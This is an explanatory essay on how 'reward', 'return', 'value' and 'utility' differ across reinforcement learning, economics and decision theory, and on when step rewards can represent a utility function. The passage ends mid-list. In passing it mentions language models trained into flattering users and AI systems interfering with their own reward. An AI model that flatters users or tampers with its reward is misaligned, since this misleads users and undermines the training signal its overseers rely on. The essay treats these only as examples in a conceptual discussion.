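# Reward, value and utility: how loose use of the three words misleads arguments about AI alignment

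## What are reward, return and value in reinforcement learning?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people want. Arguments about alignment rely on the words "reward", "value" and "utility" because developers shape much of a modern system's behavior with a number called reward, and forecasts of what the system will do often depend on how that number affects it.

The number comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Researchers have long tested its methods on board games and robots. AI companies now also use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give answers people prefer and to solve mathematics and programming problems. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes the basic setting as a loop in which an agent observes its environment,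 acts, and observes the result.

### The basic terms

The *state* (s) is the situation at one moment, for example the position on a chessboard. An *action* (a) is something the system can do in that state, such as a legal move. The *policy* (π) is the rule that turns what the system observes into what it does. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network that outputs probabilities, where π(a | s) is the chance that the system takes action a in state s. The network's behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, its *parameters* (θ), and training a policy means adjusting them.

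The *reward function* (R) is the rule or program that assigns a number to each step, and that number is the *reward* (r). People choose the reward function. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give two common designs. In a board game, the reward is 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other move. For a robot that has to reach a marked square, the reward is −1 for every step until the robot gets there.

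In the robot's case all the rewards are the same, so no single reward separates a good route from a bad one. Only the total does. That total is the *return*, and counted from step t onward it is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so faster routes score higher. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a run never ends. We can also interpret γ as an assumption that the run has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

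A return belongs to one particular run. Chance can enter through the policy's probabilities or through the environment, so the same policy can start twice from the same state and collect two different returns. The *value function* (V) averages over all those possible runs:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Here E is the probability-weighted average over runs that start in state s and follow the policy π. The reward function gives a reward at each step. Values are forecasts of return, and an algorithm that uses them has to estimate them from experience.

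### One corridor, several numbers

Murphy's worked example is a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The system can move up or down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. A policy that always moves down, starting from the top cell, therefore collects the rewards 0, 0, 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81

Nothing here is random, so the value of the top cell under this policy is also 0.81, although the reward there is 0. The middle cell has a value of 0.9 and the bottom cell a value of 1.

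The values depend heavily on the discount, even when the reward function stays the same. At γ = 0 only the bottom cell has any value, because a reward even one step later adds nothing to the return. At γ = 1 all three cells have a value of 1. In the middle cell, the best return after moving up then equals the best return after moving down, because a system that goes up can still turn round and the delay doesn't reduce its return.

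Values also change with the policy. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin at every cell to decide between up and down, with γ back at 0.9. It will now often leave by the wrong exit or dawdle on the way to the right one. The values of the three cells, from top to bottom, drop to about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. So "the value of this state" is an incomplete phrase until somebody names a policy. (Textbooks often leave the policy out when they mean the best possible one, and write V* for that case.)

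Two more quantities say how good a single action is. The *action-value function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between that and the policy's own average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the top cell, the coin-tossing policy moves up or down with equal probability. Moving up ends the run with nothing, so its Q is 0. Moving down leads to the middle cell, so its Q is 0.9 × 0.38, or about 0.34. The value of the top cell is the average of the two, 0.17. The advantage is therefore +0.17 for moving down and −0.17 for moving up. Both moves have a reward of 0, so the reward alone would make them look equally good. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so an advantage measures how good an action is relative to the policy's average, not in absolute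 terms.

An algorithm can learn values without waiting for the end of a run, because the value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This relation is called the Bellman equation. In temporal-difference learning, the algorithm moves its estimate V(s) slightly toward r + γV(s′) after each step, where r is the reward it just received and s′ is the next state. A late reward therefore changes the estimates for earlier cells one at a time, starting with the one nearest the reward.

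Knox gives an example in which confusing reward with return would be a serious mistake. A car drives for four steps, collecting +1 for progress on each, and crashes on the fifth for a reward of −1. A second car stays parked and collects 0 five times. The crash is the only step with a negative reward, so a designer who checked the rewards one by one might conclude that the function penalizes crashing. But reinforcement learning ranks behavior by return, which is +3 for the car that crashes and 0 for the parked car. In a 2023 review of published reward functions for self-driving cars, Knox and four co-authors found that seven of the nine they could check this way gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking spot.

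Even careful writers use "value" in its everyday sense alongside the technical one. In a single sentence, Murphy says the agent uses the reward function "to measure the value of performing an action" and defines V as the value function. In a textbook, the accompanying formulas make clear which sense is meant, but most essays on alignment don't include formulas.

### How reward changes a policy

Many training methods, including the main ones for language models, adjust the policy directly, by a rule known as the *policy gradient*. The simplest version, REINFORCE, lets the policy act, observes the return, and then changes the parameters:

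θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The algorithm multiplies this direction by the return G and by the *learning rate* η, a small number that keeps each update small. In a run of several steps, the algorithm adds up one such term for every action, each with the return that followed that action.

A toy policy with two actions, A and B, illustrates the rule. Its only parameters are a score for each action, x for A and y for B. The probability of A is exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y)). Both scores start at 0, so each action initially has a probability of 1/2. The learning rate is 0.1, and the run ends after one action, so the return equals the reward.

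1. The policy picks A, which had a probability of 0.50.
2. The reward function assigns a reward of 1.
3. For a policy of this form the last factor in the rule is 1 − 0.50 = 0.5 for the score of the chosen action and −0.5 for the other score.
4. The score of A rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the score of B falls by 0.05.
5. The probability of A is now exp(0.05) / (exp(0.05) + exp(−0.05)), or about 0.525.

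A reward of 2 would have moved the probability to about 0.55, and a reward of −1 would have moved it down to about 0.475. In this algorithm, the reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the parameters.

In practice the algorithm first subtracts a *baseline*, b, so the multiplier is G − b. If the baseline in the example is 1, the multiplier is 1 − 1 = 0, so the same reward leaves both scores unchanged and the probability of A stays at 0.50. With a baseline of 2, the same reward would make A less likely. So we can't tell from the statement "the model got a reward for doing A" whether training made A more common.

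Subtracting a baseline b does not change the average update, provided b does not depend on the action taken. In this example, the policy is equally likely to pick A or B. The subtraction lowers the score of A by 0.05 × b when the policy picks A and raises it by the same amount when the policy picks B, so the two effects cancel on average. The baseline is useful because it makes individual updates less noisy. The usual choice is an estimate of V(s), the return the policy can expect from state s, which makes G − b an estimate of the advantage. An algorithm that learns a policy together with such an estimate is called an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic.

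Training a separate critic for a large language model takes a lot of computation. Murphy describes a popular method that avoids this, called GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often about eight. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and each correct answer scores 0.75 above it. If six are correct, each scores only 0.25 above the average. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so the push toward a correct answer is a third as strong. If all eight are correct, there is no push at all,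 even though each answer still earns a reward of 1.

### Does the policy ever see the reward?

In the toy example, the policy did not receive the reward as an input. Murphy's general notation also keeps reward out of the policy's inputs. The learning algorithm computes new parameters from the old parameters, the action, the system's internal state and the reward, while the policy computes an action from only the internal state and the parameters. A network can therefore go through millions of updates without ever receiving a reward as an input.

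A policy's input need not include reward, but in some problems it makes sense to give the policy a record of past rewards. The standard example is a system that has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. For that problem, Murphy includes earlier rewards in the history from which the system forms its beliefs. Whether a given policy receives reward information depends on its design, which has to be checked in each case.

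The word "agent" obscures this because textbooks commonly use it for the policy and the learning algorithm together. It is fair to say that the two together try to maximize return, since the updates push expected return upward. But people often later use the policy alone. Knox distinguishes two perspectives along similar lines. In the familiar one, the agent pursues reward by continually looking for policies with a higher average return. In the other, a reward function and a discount factor rank all possible policies by expected return, and no learning is involved. Neither perspective describes what happens inside a trained network, and whether such a network comes to want reward is a separate, disputed question.

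A textbook can also be inconsistent about where reward comes from. In one of Murphy's diagrams, the agent computes rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. A few pages later, in the definition of a *Markov decision process* (the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards), the reward comes from the environment. The mathematics works with either convention, but anyone arguing about an AI system that interferes with its own reward has to specify which physical arrangement they mean.

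Other families of algorithms do use estimates of reward or return to choose actions. Q-learning explicitly estimates the return from each action, Q(s, a), and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Model-based* methods learn a model of the environment that predicts the next state and reward for each action, and they can search it for a sequence of actions with a high predicted return. Methods that learn a policy or a value function without such a model are *model-free*.

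If the designers of the corridor move the reward of 1 from the bottom exit to the top one, a model-free policy that has learned to go down will keep going down until new runs and updates have changed its parameters. A planner changes course as soon as its model of reward includes the move, because it uses that model to recompute its route. The statement that a planner picks the action it predicts will lead to the most reward literally describes its program. The same statement about a network trained by policy gradient is a claim about what the network has learned to compute, and it needs separate evidence because the update rule neither requires the network to represent reward nor prevents it from doing so.

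### Training and deployment

During training, the policy acts, a grader (such as a person, a test suite or another network) scores the result, and the algorithm updates the parameters. During deployment, when people use the finished system, the policy still turns inputs into outputs, but its parameters ordinarily stay fixed. There is then no update for a reward to scale, and usually no program computes a reward. If the developers deleted the reward function on the day of release, an ordinary chatbot would give the same answers.

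The claim that a deployed model "is rewarded for" flattering its users normally describes its past training. The claim can be true and important, since past updates produced the current policy. But it describes how the habit arose, and the habit may persist where there is no reward.

There are exceptions, such as systems that keep learning while people use them. A planner also uses its model of reward in deployment, because it needs that model to choose actions. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The score directly affects the output without changing any parameters.

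### Language models with one score per response

Reward and return are the same in much of the training of language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, sets up the problem as many practitioners do. The state is the prompt, x, and the action is the entire response, y. The grader gives one reward, r(x, y), and the run ends. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average r(x, y) over the prompts in the data.

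When a language model's whole response is treated as a single action, it earns one reward, so the return equals that reward whatever the discount. Researchers call this arrangement a *contextual bandit*. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) argues that this description is more fitting because a full response brings an immediate reward and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that, unlike in the classic setting, the reward attaches to the whole response, no state follows from the action, and discounting drops out. In robotics and similar control problems, by contrast, researchers who train systems with human feedback usually treat the score of a run as a sum over its steps, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. That lets them spread the credit for a good run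 across the actions that produced it.

Value still differs from reward and return in this case. Suppose a model solves a math problem in 30 percent of its attempts, and the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every reward and every return is 0 or 1, but the value of the prompt under that policy is 0.3. The advantage is 0.7 for a correct answer and −0.3 for a wrong one.

Reward and return differ again if we describe the same training run token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), as Murphy also does. Each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the reward is 0 for every token except the last, which receives the score of the whole response. A token in the middle of a correct answer then has a reward of 0 and, without discounting, a return of 1. Both descriptions are correct, so a writer who mentions "the reward for this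 step" should say which one they are using.

The match has two further limits. First, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues' training objective is the average reward minus τ times a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from the old ones, where τ sets the penalty's strength. The policy that scores best on this objective is generally not the one with the highest reward. Second, some systems work over many turns, for example by searching the web, running code and reading the result. Their early actions change what they face later, and the reward may come only at the end, so we again need the concepts of return, discount and value.

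### The same quantities in other fields

Several disciplines have their own names for these numbers. Control theorists minimize *costs*, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Liu and colleagues translate the reward of a response into statistical language as a *latent utility*, a hidden score that statisticians infer from people's choices between responses. Knox equates the utility of utility theory with the return and lists no equivalent for single-step reward, because utility theory scores whole outcomes. Treating "reward" and "utility" as synonyms therefore ignores the difference between one step and an entire run, whatever else economists mean by "utility". Knox also objects that the "reward function" in training from human feedback is not a reward function in the usual sense, because people supply preferences and demonstrations instead of rewards.

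| Field | Score for one step | Score for a whole run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | reward | return (its expected value is the value function) |
| Control theory, motion planning | cost, with the sign reversed | total cost, with the sign reversed |
| Evolutionary algorithms | no separate name | fitness |
| Utility theory | no separate name | utility |
| Optimization | no separate name | objective function (strictly, the expected return) |
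| Statistics, for language models with one score per response | latent utility | the same number |

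## What does "utility" mean in economics, and what did mixing its meanings cost?

Knox's pairing of utility with return fits only one of the meanings economists have given "utility". In plain English the word means usefulness. Over two centuries it came to mean the usefulness of things in making people happy, then the happiness itself, and then a number that summarizes a person's preferences. The old meanings stayed in use, and some well-known arguments switch from one meaning to another.

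### From usefulness to a number

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined utility as an object's tendency "to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". By this definition a loaf of bread has utility, and the person who eats it gets happiness. Bentham built a moral theory, utilitarianism, on the principle that we should judge actions by their tendency to increase happiness. In a note of 1822 he complained that the word "utility" points less clearly to pleasure and pain than "happiness" does, and that this had kept people from accepting the principle.

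Economists already used "utility" for the power of things to serve people when Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), tied it to Bentham's account of pleasure and pain. He used the word in three ways within a few pages. He quoted Bentham's definition with approval. He then added that the person's own "will or inclination" is the only test of what is useful, so anything people want and work for has utility for them. Later he called utility "actually identical with" the addition to a person's happiness. The three uses agree for people who want exactly what will make them happy, but differ for someone who craves a drink that will make him miserable.

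The philosopher John Broome (1999) writes in *‘Utility’*, an essay first published in 1991, that economists after Jevons came to use "a person's utility" to mean the person's own good, and no longer the usefulness of anything.

Jevons's best-known result relies on amounts of happiness. We can't live without water, yet we pay little for it, because we usually have so much that one more gallon adds almost nothing to our happiness. This explanation compares the sizes of different additions to happiness. Early in the 20th century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that such sizes made sense. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that they thought people's choices were the only secure basis for talk of utility. Economists followed them, the economist John Harsanyi writes in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, because doing so freed economics from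 an outdated psychology of pleasure, and because anyone can observe choices, whereas happiness is open only to introspection.

In the ordinalist sense, a utility function is any assignment of numbers that gives higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and −7. Only the order of the numbers reflects her preferences, so it is meaningless to say that coffee has fifty times the utility of tea.

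This reverses the explanation. For Jevons, Ann chooses coffee because it adds more to her happiness, whereas for the ordinalists, coffee has the higher utility because she prefers it. In the ordinalist sense, "people maximize their utility" is true by definition of anyone with consistent preferences. If Ann would rather pay for a stranger's meal than eat her own, the stranger's meal has the higher utility for her, even if she goes to bed hungry and unhappy. Harsanyi remarks that economists could drop the word "utility" and speak only of preferences, though this would be less convenient.

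### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

An order of preference doesn't settle what Ann should do when outcomes are uncertain. Whether she would swap her tea for a coin toss between coffee and water depends on how much better than tea the coffee is for her, and how much worse the water. According to Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, economists had hardly finished removing numerical utility from their theories when a new version of it arrived, in the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The mathematician and the economist proved that preferences between gambles contain enough information to build a scale with meaningful distances, provided they satisfy four axioms:

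- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
- *Independence*: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one she prefers. If Ann prefers tea to juice, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between juice and cake.

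By the theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy all four conditions has a utility function u whose expected value ranks gambles exactly as she does. We can build Ann's function in a few steps.

1. Give her worst outcome, water, the number 0 and her best, coffee, the number 1.
2. Look for the chance of coffee (with water otherwise) that she finds exactly as good as tea for certain. Continuity guarantees that there is one. Say it is 0.7.
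3. Set u(tea) = 0.7.

By independence, Ann won't mind if we replace tea in any gamble with a 0.7 chance of coffee and a 0.3 chance of water. We can therefore reduce every gamble over the three drinks to an overall chance of coffee, which equals the gamble's expected utility. She prefers the gamble with the higher chance. The coin toss between coffee and water has an expected utility of 0.5, below tea's 0.7, so she keeps her tea.

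The 0 and the 1 in the first step were arbitrary. We could have given water 50 and coffee 150, which would put tea at 120 and leave Ann's ranking of every gamble unchanged. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b, for any b and any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Ratios between differences stay the same on all these scales, so the step from water to tea is always 7/3 of the step from tea to coffee.

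Other changes to the numbers break the representation. If we square Ann's utilities, we get 0, 0.49 and 1, which are still in the right order. But the coin toss now has an expected value of 0.5, higher than tea's 0.49, even though Ann prefers the tea.

Each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so the theorem gives no meaning to the sum of two people's utilities. The theorem concerns the consistency of Ann's preferences between whole outcomes. It doesn't require her to pursue utility or feel satisfied, although von Neumann and Morgenstern make utility sound like a goal when they open their book with the economist's task of describing how an individual tries to obtain "a maximum of utility". Splitting an outcome's utility into a sum of rewards for separate steps requires further conditions.

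### How two meanings became one assumption

Economists evaluating a policy often add up how well off everybody is, using a formula such as W = u₁ + u₂ + …, where u stands for a person's wellbeing. In the theory of choice, u is instead the number that represents preferences. According to Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, using the word "utility" for both led economists into a specific error.

Someone who satisfies the four axioms ranks gambles only by their expected utility, so she is neutral about risk to her utility. This is true only because we constructed the number that way. If "utility" also means her wellbeing, she seems to be neutral about risk to her wellbeing too, but that is a substantial claim about what is good for a person, and Broome finds it implausible.

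Take a choice between one unit of wellbeing for certain and a gamble with even odds of two units or none. The expected wellbeing is the same:

½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

If a person's utility is equal to her wellbeing, the two options tie. Now suppose her utility is the square root of her wellbeing. The certain unit has a utility of √1 = 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of

½ × √2 + ½ × √0 ≈ 0.71

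She prefers the certain unit, and would accept half a unit for certain in place of the gamble, since √0.5 is also about 0.71. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms, so a person can be rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard and still dislike risk to her wellbeing. The same is true of any curve that rises ever more slowly.

Broome calls the assumption of neutrality "Bernoulli's Hypothesis", after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 Bernoulli showed that expected-utility reasoning allows people to prefer $100 for certain to even odds of $200 or nothing. He didn't allow for the same caution about wellbeing. The double meaning of "utility" can't have misled him, because he wrote in Latin and used *emolumentum*. A translator rendered it as "utility" in 1954, which Broome thinks was a bad translation.

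So the assumption is older than the confusion. Broome is explaining why it survived after 1944, when economists had a theorem that made it unnecessary, and he offers the confusion only as "the most likely explanation". His detailed evidence comes from one economist, Harsanyi, though Broome considers him typical. He also blames the assumption for bringing expected utility theory into disrepute in the first half of the 20th century, because economists thought the theory committed them to neutrality about risk to wellbeing.

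### Arrow's objection and Harsanyi's answer

In a 1951 passage that Broome quotes in full, Kenneth Arrow pointed out that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and describe a person as maximizing the expected value of the square root of her utility. Her behavior would be the same. The original scale is more convenient for stating the rule, but Arrow saw no "special ethical significance" in it. If economists used it to decide who should get what, he wrote, they would let people's "tastes … for gambling" govern the distribution of income.

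A small example shows how bad that could be. Suppose Ann and Ben have four units of wellbeing to divide between them. Ann is cautious about gambles with her wellbeing, and its square root represents her preferences. Ben is neutral, so his wellbeing itself represents his. A planner who adds the two utilities gets the highest total, 4.25, by giving Ann a quarter of a unit and Ben the remaining 3.75. Equal shares would total only 3.41. The division involves no chance at all, yet Ann loses nearly everything because she dislikes gambling. (Rescaling one of the two utilities would change the split, which is another reason to distrust the sum.)

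Harsanyi rejected Arrow's view. In 1975 he argued that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is more than a record of someone's attitude to risk. He wrote that "as its name shows, it is a utility function", and that its main purpose is to show how much subjective importance a person attaches to various goals. He concluded that such functions have a legitimate place in ethics. Broome replies that the name doesn't show this, because "utility" means usefulness in ordinary English and a representation of preferences in economic theory, and neither is the same as Harsanyi's "subjective importance".

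Harsanyi's later work also makes it harder to infer wellbeing directly from a person's choices. He describes a patient, Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that won't help because he wrongly believes it is the best one. Ron's actual preferences favor that drug, but Harsanyi says that for ethics we should build the utility function from the preferences Ron would have if he knew the facts.

Harsanyi's position still has some merit, because how much Ann cares about coffee does affect her utility numbers. Any dislike of risk itself also affects them, and we can't separate the two by looking at her choices between gambles. In the square-root example, the person may dislike risk to her wellbeing, or we may have mismeasured her wellbeing, so that what we called the second unit was a smaller improvement than the first.

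### The better argument

Broome thinks Harsanyi could have defended his view with a theorem of his own. Mongin and Pivato (2018) credit Harsanyi's papers of 1953 and 1955 with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty, at a time when other economists were leaving uncertainty out. The 1955 theorem, as Broome restates it, has three premises:

- What is better for each person, among uncertain prospects, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
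- What is better overall satisfies them too.
- A prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, and two prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good overall.

It follows that we can rank outcomes overall by adding up each person's utility, if the scales are suitably chosen. Harsanyi took this to prove utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. That reading requires each person's utility to measure how much wellbeing she has.

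If utility is instead the square root of wellbeing, the same theorem supports a different moral theory. Dividing four units of wellbeing equally between two people gives a total utility of √2 + √2, or about 2.83, while giving all four to one of them gives 2. The equal division is therefore better, even though total wellbeing is the same. This theory is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Under the theorem, the same curve also determines both how bad inequality is and how bad risk is.

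To defend the utilitarian reading, Broome asks what it means for one difference in wellbeing to be larger than another. A plausible answer is that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Suppose a middling outcome for certain is better for someone than even odds of a good outcome or a bad one. Compared with the middling outcome, the gamble offers a possible gain and a possible loss, and since it is worse overall, the loss counts for more. We might therefore say that the step from middling down to bad is the larger amount of wellbeing. The utilities agree, since

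u(middling) > ½ u(good) + ½ u(bad)

is the same statement as

u(middling) − u(bad) > u(good) − u(middling)

Broome calls this argument weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse simply because risk to wellbeing is bad. Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it. Under his premises, the same differences in utility determine both how a person's possible gains weigh against her possible losses and how her gains weigh against other people's losses. That makes it much more plausible that utility measures the amount of her wellbeing. Prioritarians can still reject this measure, but then they have to say how else they would measure wellbeing.

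This is a real argument that doesn't depend on the function's name, but Broome complains that philosophers keep skipping it. His example is a 2009 paper by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, which sets out to refute prioritarianism. They use "utility" to mean how well a person's life is going and also assume that it is the von Neumann–Morgenstern number, so they take for granted a central point in the dispute they want to settle.

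### Is the dispute only about words?

Broome proposes that we stop using "utility" to mean a person's good, since "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit" are available. The economist Amartya Sen (1991) commented on Broome's 1991 essay in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology*, and Broome answered with *A Reply to Sen*.

In the 1970s, Sen and Harsanyi argued over whether von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers measure welfare. Greaves quotes both sides in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen called the numbers "V-values" and granted that they help to predict choices under uncertainty, but he saw "no obligation" to mean them whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted us to evaluate policies with these numbers while refusing to call them welfare, and he described this as a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point.

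Greaves still defends Harsanyi. Sen's objection presupposes that wellbeing already comes in definite amounts, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale might or might not match. Greaves tentatively concludes that before the 1940s words like "well-being" had no such fixed scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no fact about whether the gap was twice as large as some other gap. If so, the quarrel over whether Harsanyi's scale was the right one is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because he was free to propose a scale.

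If Greaves is right, the square-root example needs more care, because "two units of wellbeing" means nothing until someone has chosen a scale. But her defense doesn't support the argument from the name. Choosing the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale as the measure of wellbeing makes neutrality about risk to wellbeing true by definition, so that neutrality is neither a discovery about people nor evidence against someone who measures wellbeing differently.

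### Decision utility and experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues returned to Bentham's subject, pleasure and pain, and measured it. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels. Its example is a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

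People with normal memories show a similar gap. In one experiment, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but lasted 30 seconds longer, during which the experimenter slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The volunteers then chose which trial to repeat, and 69 percent chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 who had reported a clear drop in pain toward the end. In a second group of 37, who didn't have to rate their pain during the trials, 65 percent chose the longer one.

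Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among patients who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, that average correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the procedure, while the procedure's length correlated at only 0.03. In a randomized trial of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came before, and that half remembered the procedure as less bad.

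Whether the volunteers in the cold-water experiment maximized utility depends on what the word means. If it means whatever represents their choices, the longer trial had the higher utility for most of them, and their pain ratings can't show otherwise. If it means experienced utility, most of them failed to maximize it, because they chose 30 extra seconds of pain with no benefit in return. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that "decisions maximize utility" can be a testable claim, and is sometimes false. They limit this conclusion to short episodes that people undergo passively, and they don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters in a life.

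Experienced utility is also hard to measure. To score a whole episode, Kahneman and colleagues add up its moments. This requires *separability*, which means that replacing one stretch of an episode with a better one must improve the whole, whatever comes before and after. The sum is also neutral about time, so a holiday that starts badly and ends well scores the same as one with the same moments in reverse order. Mitrouchev (2023) argues in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* that both conditions raise philosophical problems.

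## When can a reward function stand in for a utility function?

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function scores whole outcomes, while a reward function scores single steps. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume that any goal can be expressed as step-by-step rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which Taha quotes in full in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the system receives at each step.

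On one reading the hypothesis is trivially true. Suppose the goal is just to follow one policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that we can then give a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But the same method works for a policy that loses at chess as fast as possible, so we learn very little from it. The hypothesis becomes interesting when the rewards also have to rank everything else the system might do.

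### The fifth axiom

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference ordering over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. If the ordering satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. We could then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, and the rewards would add up to the total change in utility. But this reward might depend on everything that happened earlier, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the current step.

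To guarantee a Markov reward function, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the step to multiply the difference between the two futures by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann goes to a concert or gets a sandwich. Before the toss, she must choose which of the two she would have to queue an hour for. If her preferences satisfy the axiom with γ(t) = 1, she doesn't mind which she chooses, even if she likes the concert far more.

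The theorem follows quickly from here. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and call the utility of the step on its own r(t). The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Applying this at each step in turn gives the return from reinforcement learning, except that the discount may vary between steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function and such a discount exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

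Some reasonable preferences break the fifth axiom. Suppose Ben has one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon, and cares only that they differ. Tea then coffee and coffee then tea each have a utility of 1, while two of the same drink have a utility of 0. Because each whole day has a utility, ranking gambles by expected utility satisfies the four original axioms. But after a morning tea, an afternoon coffee is better than an afternoon tea, and after a morning coffee it is worse. Under the fifth axiom, each comparison is the same difference, u(coffee) − u(tea), multiplied by a factor that is never negative, so coffee can't be better in one case and worse in the other.

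### A reward and a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from an assumption they call *memorylessness*: what has already happened doesn't change which of two futures is better. This also rules out Ben's preference. One might expect it to be enough for ordinary rewards, but they prove that it leads to two numbers for each step, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows:

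u(t, then A) = r(t) + m(t) × u(A)

A game show might have a card that doubles all later winnings. Drawing the card earns nothing itself, so its reward is 0, but its multiplier is 2. A question worth $100 without the card is worth $200 with it, so no fixed reward for answering the question is right in both cases. To get rid of the multipliers, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which forces every multiplier to be 1.

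Much of the two papers' apparent disagreement about whether rewards are enough is a difference in terminology. Bowling and colleagues allow the discount to vary with the step, which makes it a multiplier that can't exceed 1. The doubling card therefore breaks their fifth axiom, although it is memoryless. Neither theorem shows that rewards with a single fixed discount, the usual textbook arrangement, can represent every memoryless preference.

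### A task that no reward on single steps can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier approached the problem through policies. In one version, a designer sorts all policies into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward function expresses this task if it gives every acceptable policy a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. They prove that for some tasks no Markov reward function does this.

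Their simplest convincing case has two states and two actions. Suppose a system alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a green switch, and presses one switch per visit. Its policy fixes one color for each room. The two policies that choose different colors for the two rooms are acceptable, and the two that choose the same color for both are not.

Let R₁ be the total discounted reward the system collects in room 1 if it always presses red there, and define G₁, R₂ and G₂ in the same way. The values of the four policies are:

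- red then green (acceptable): R₁ + G₂
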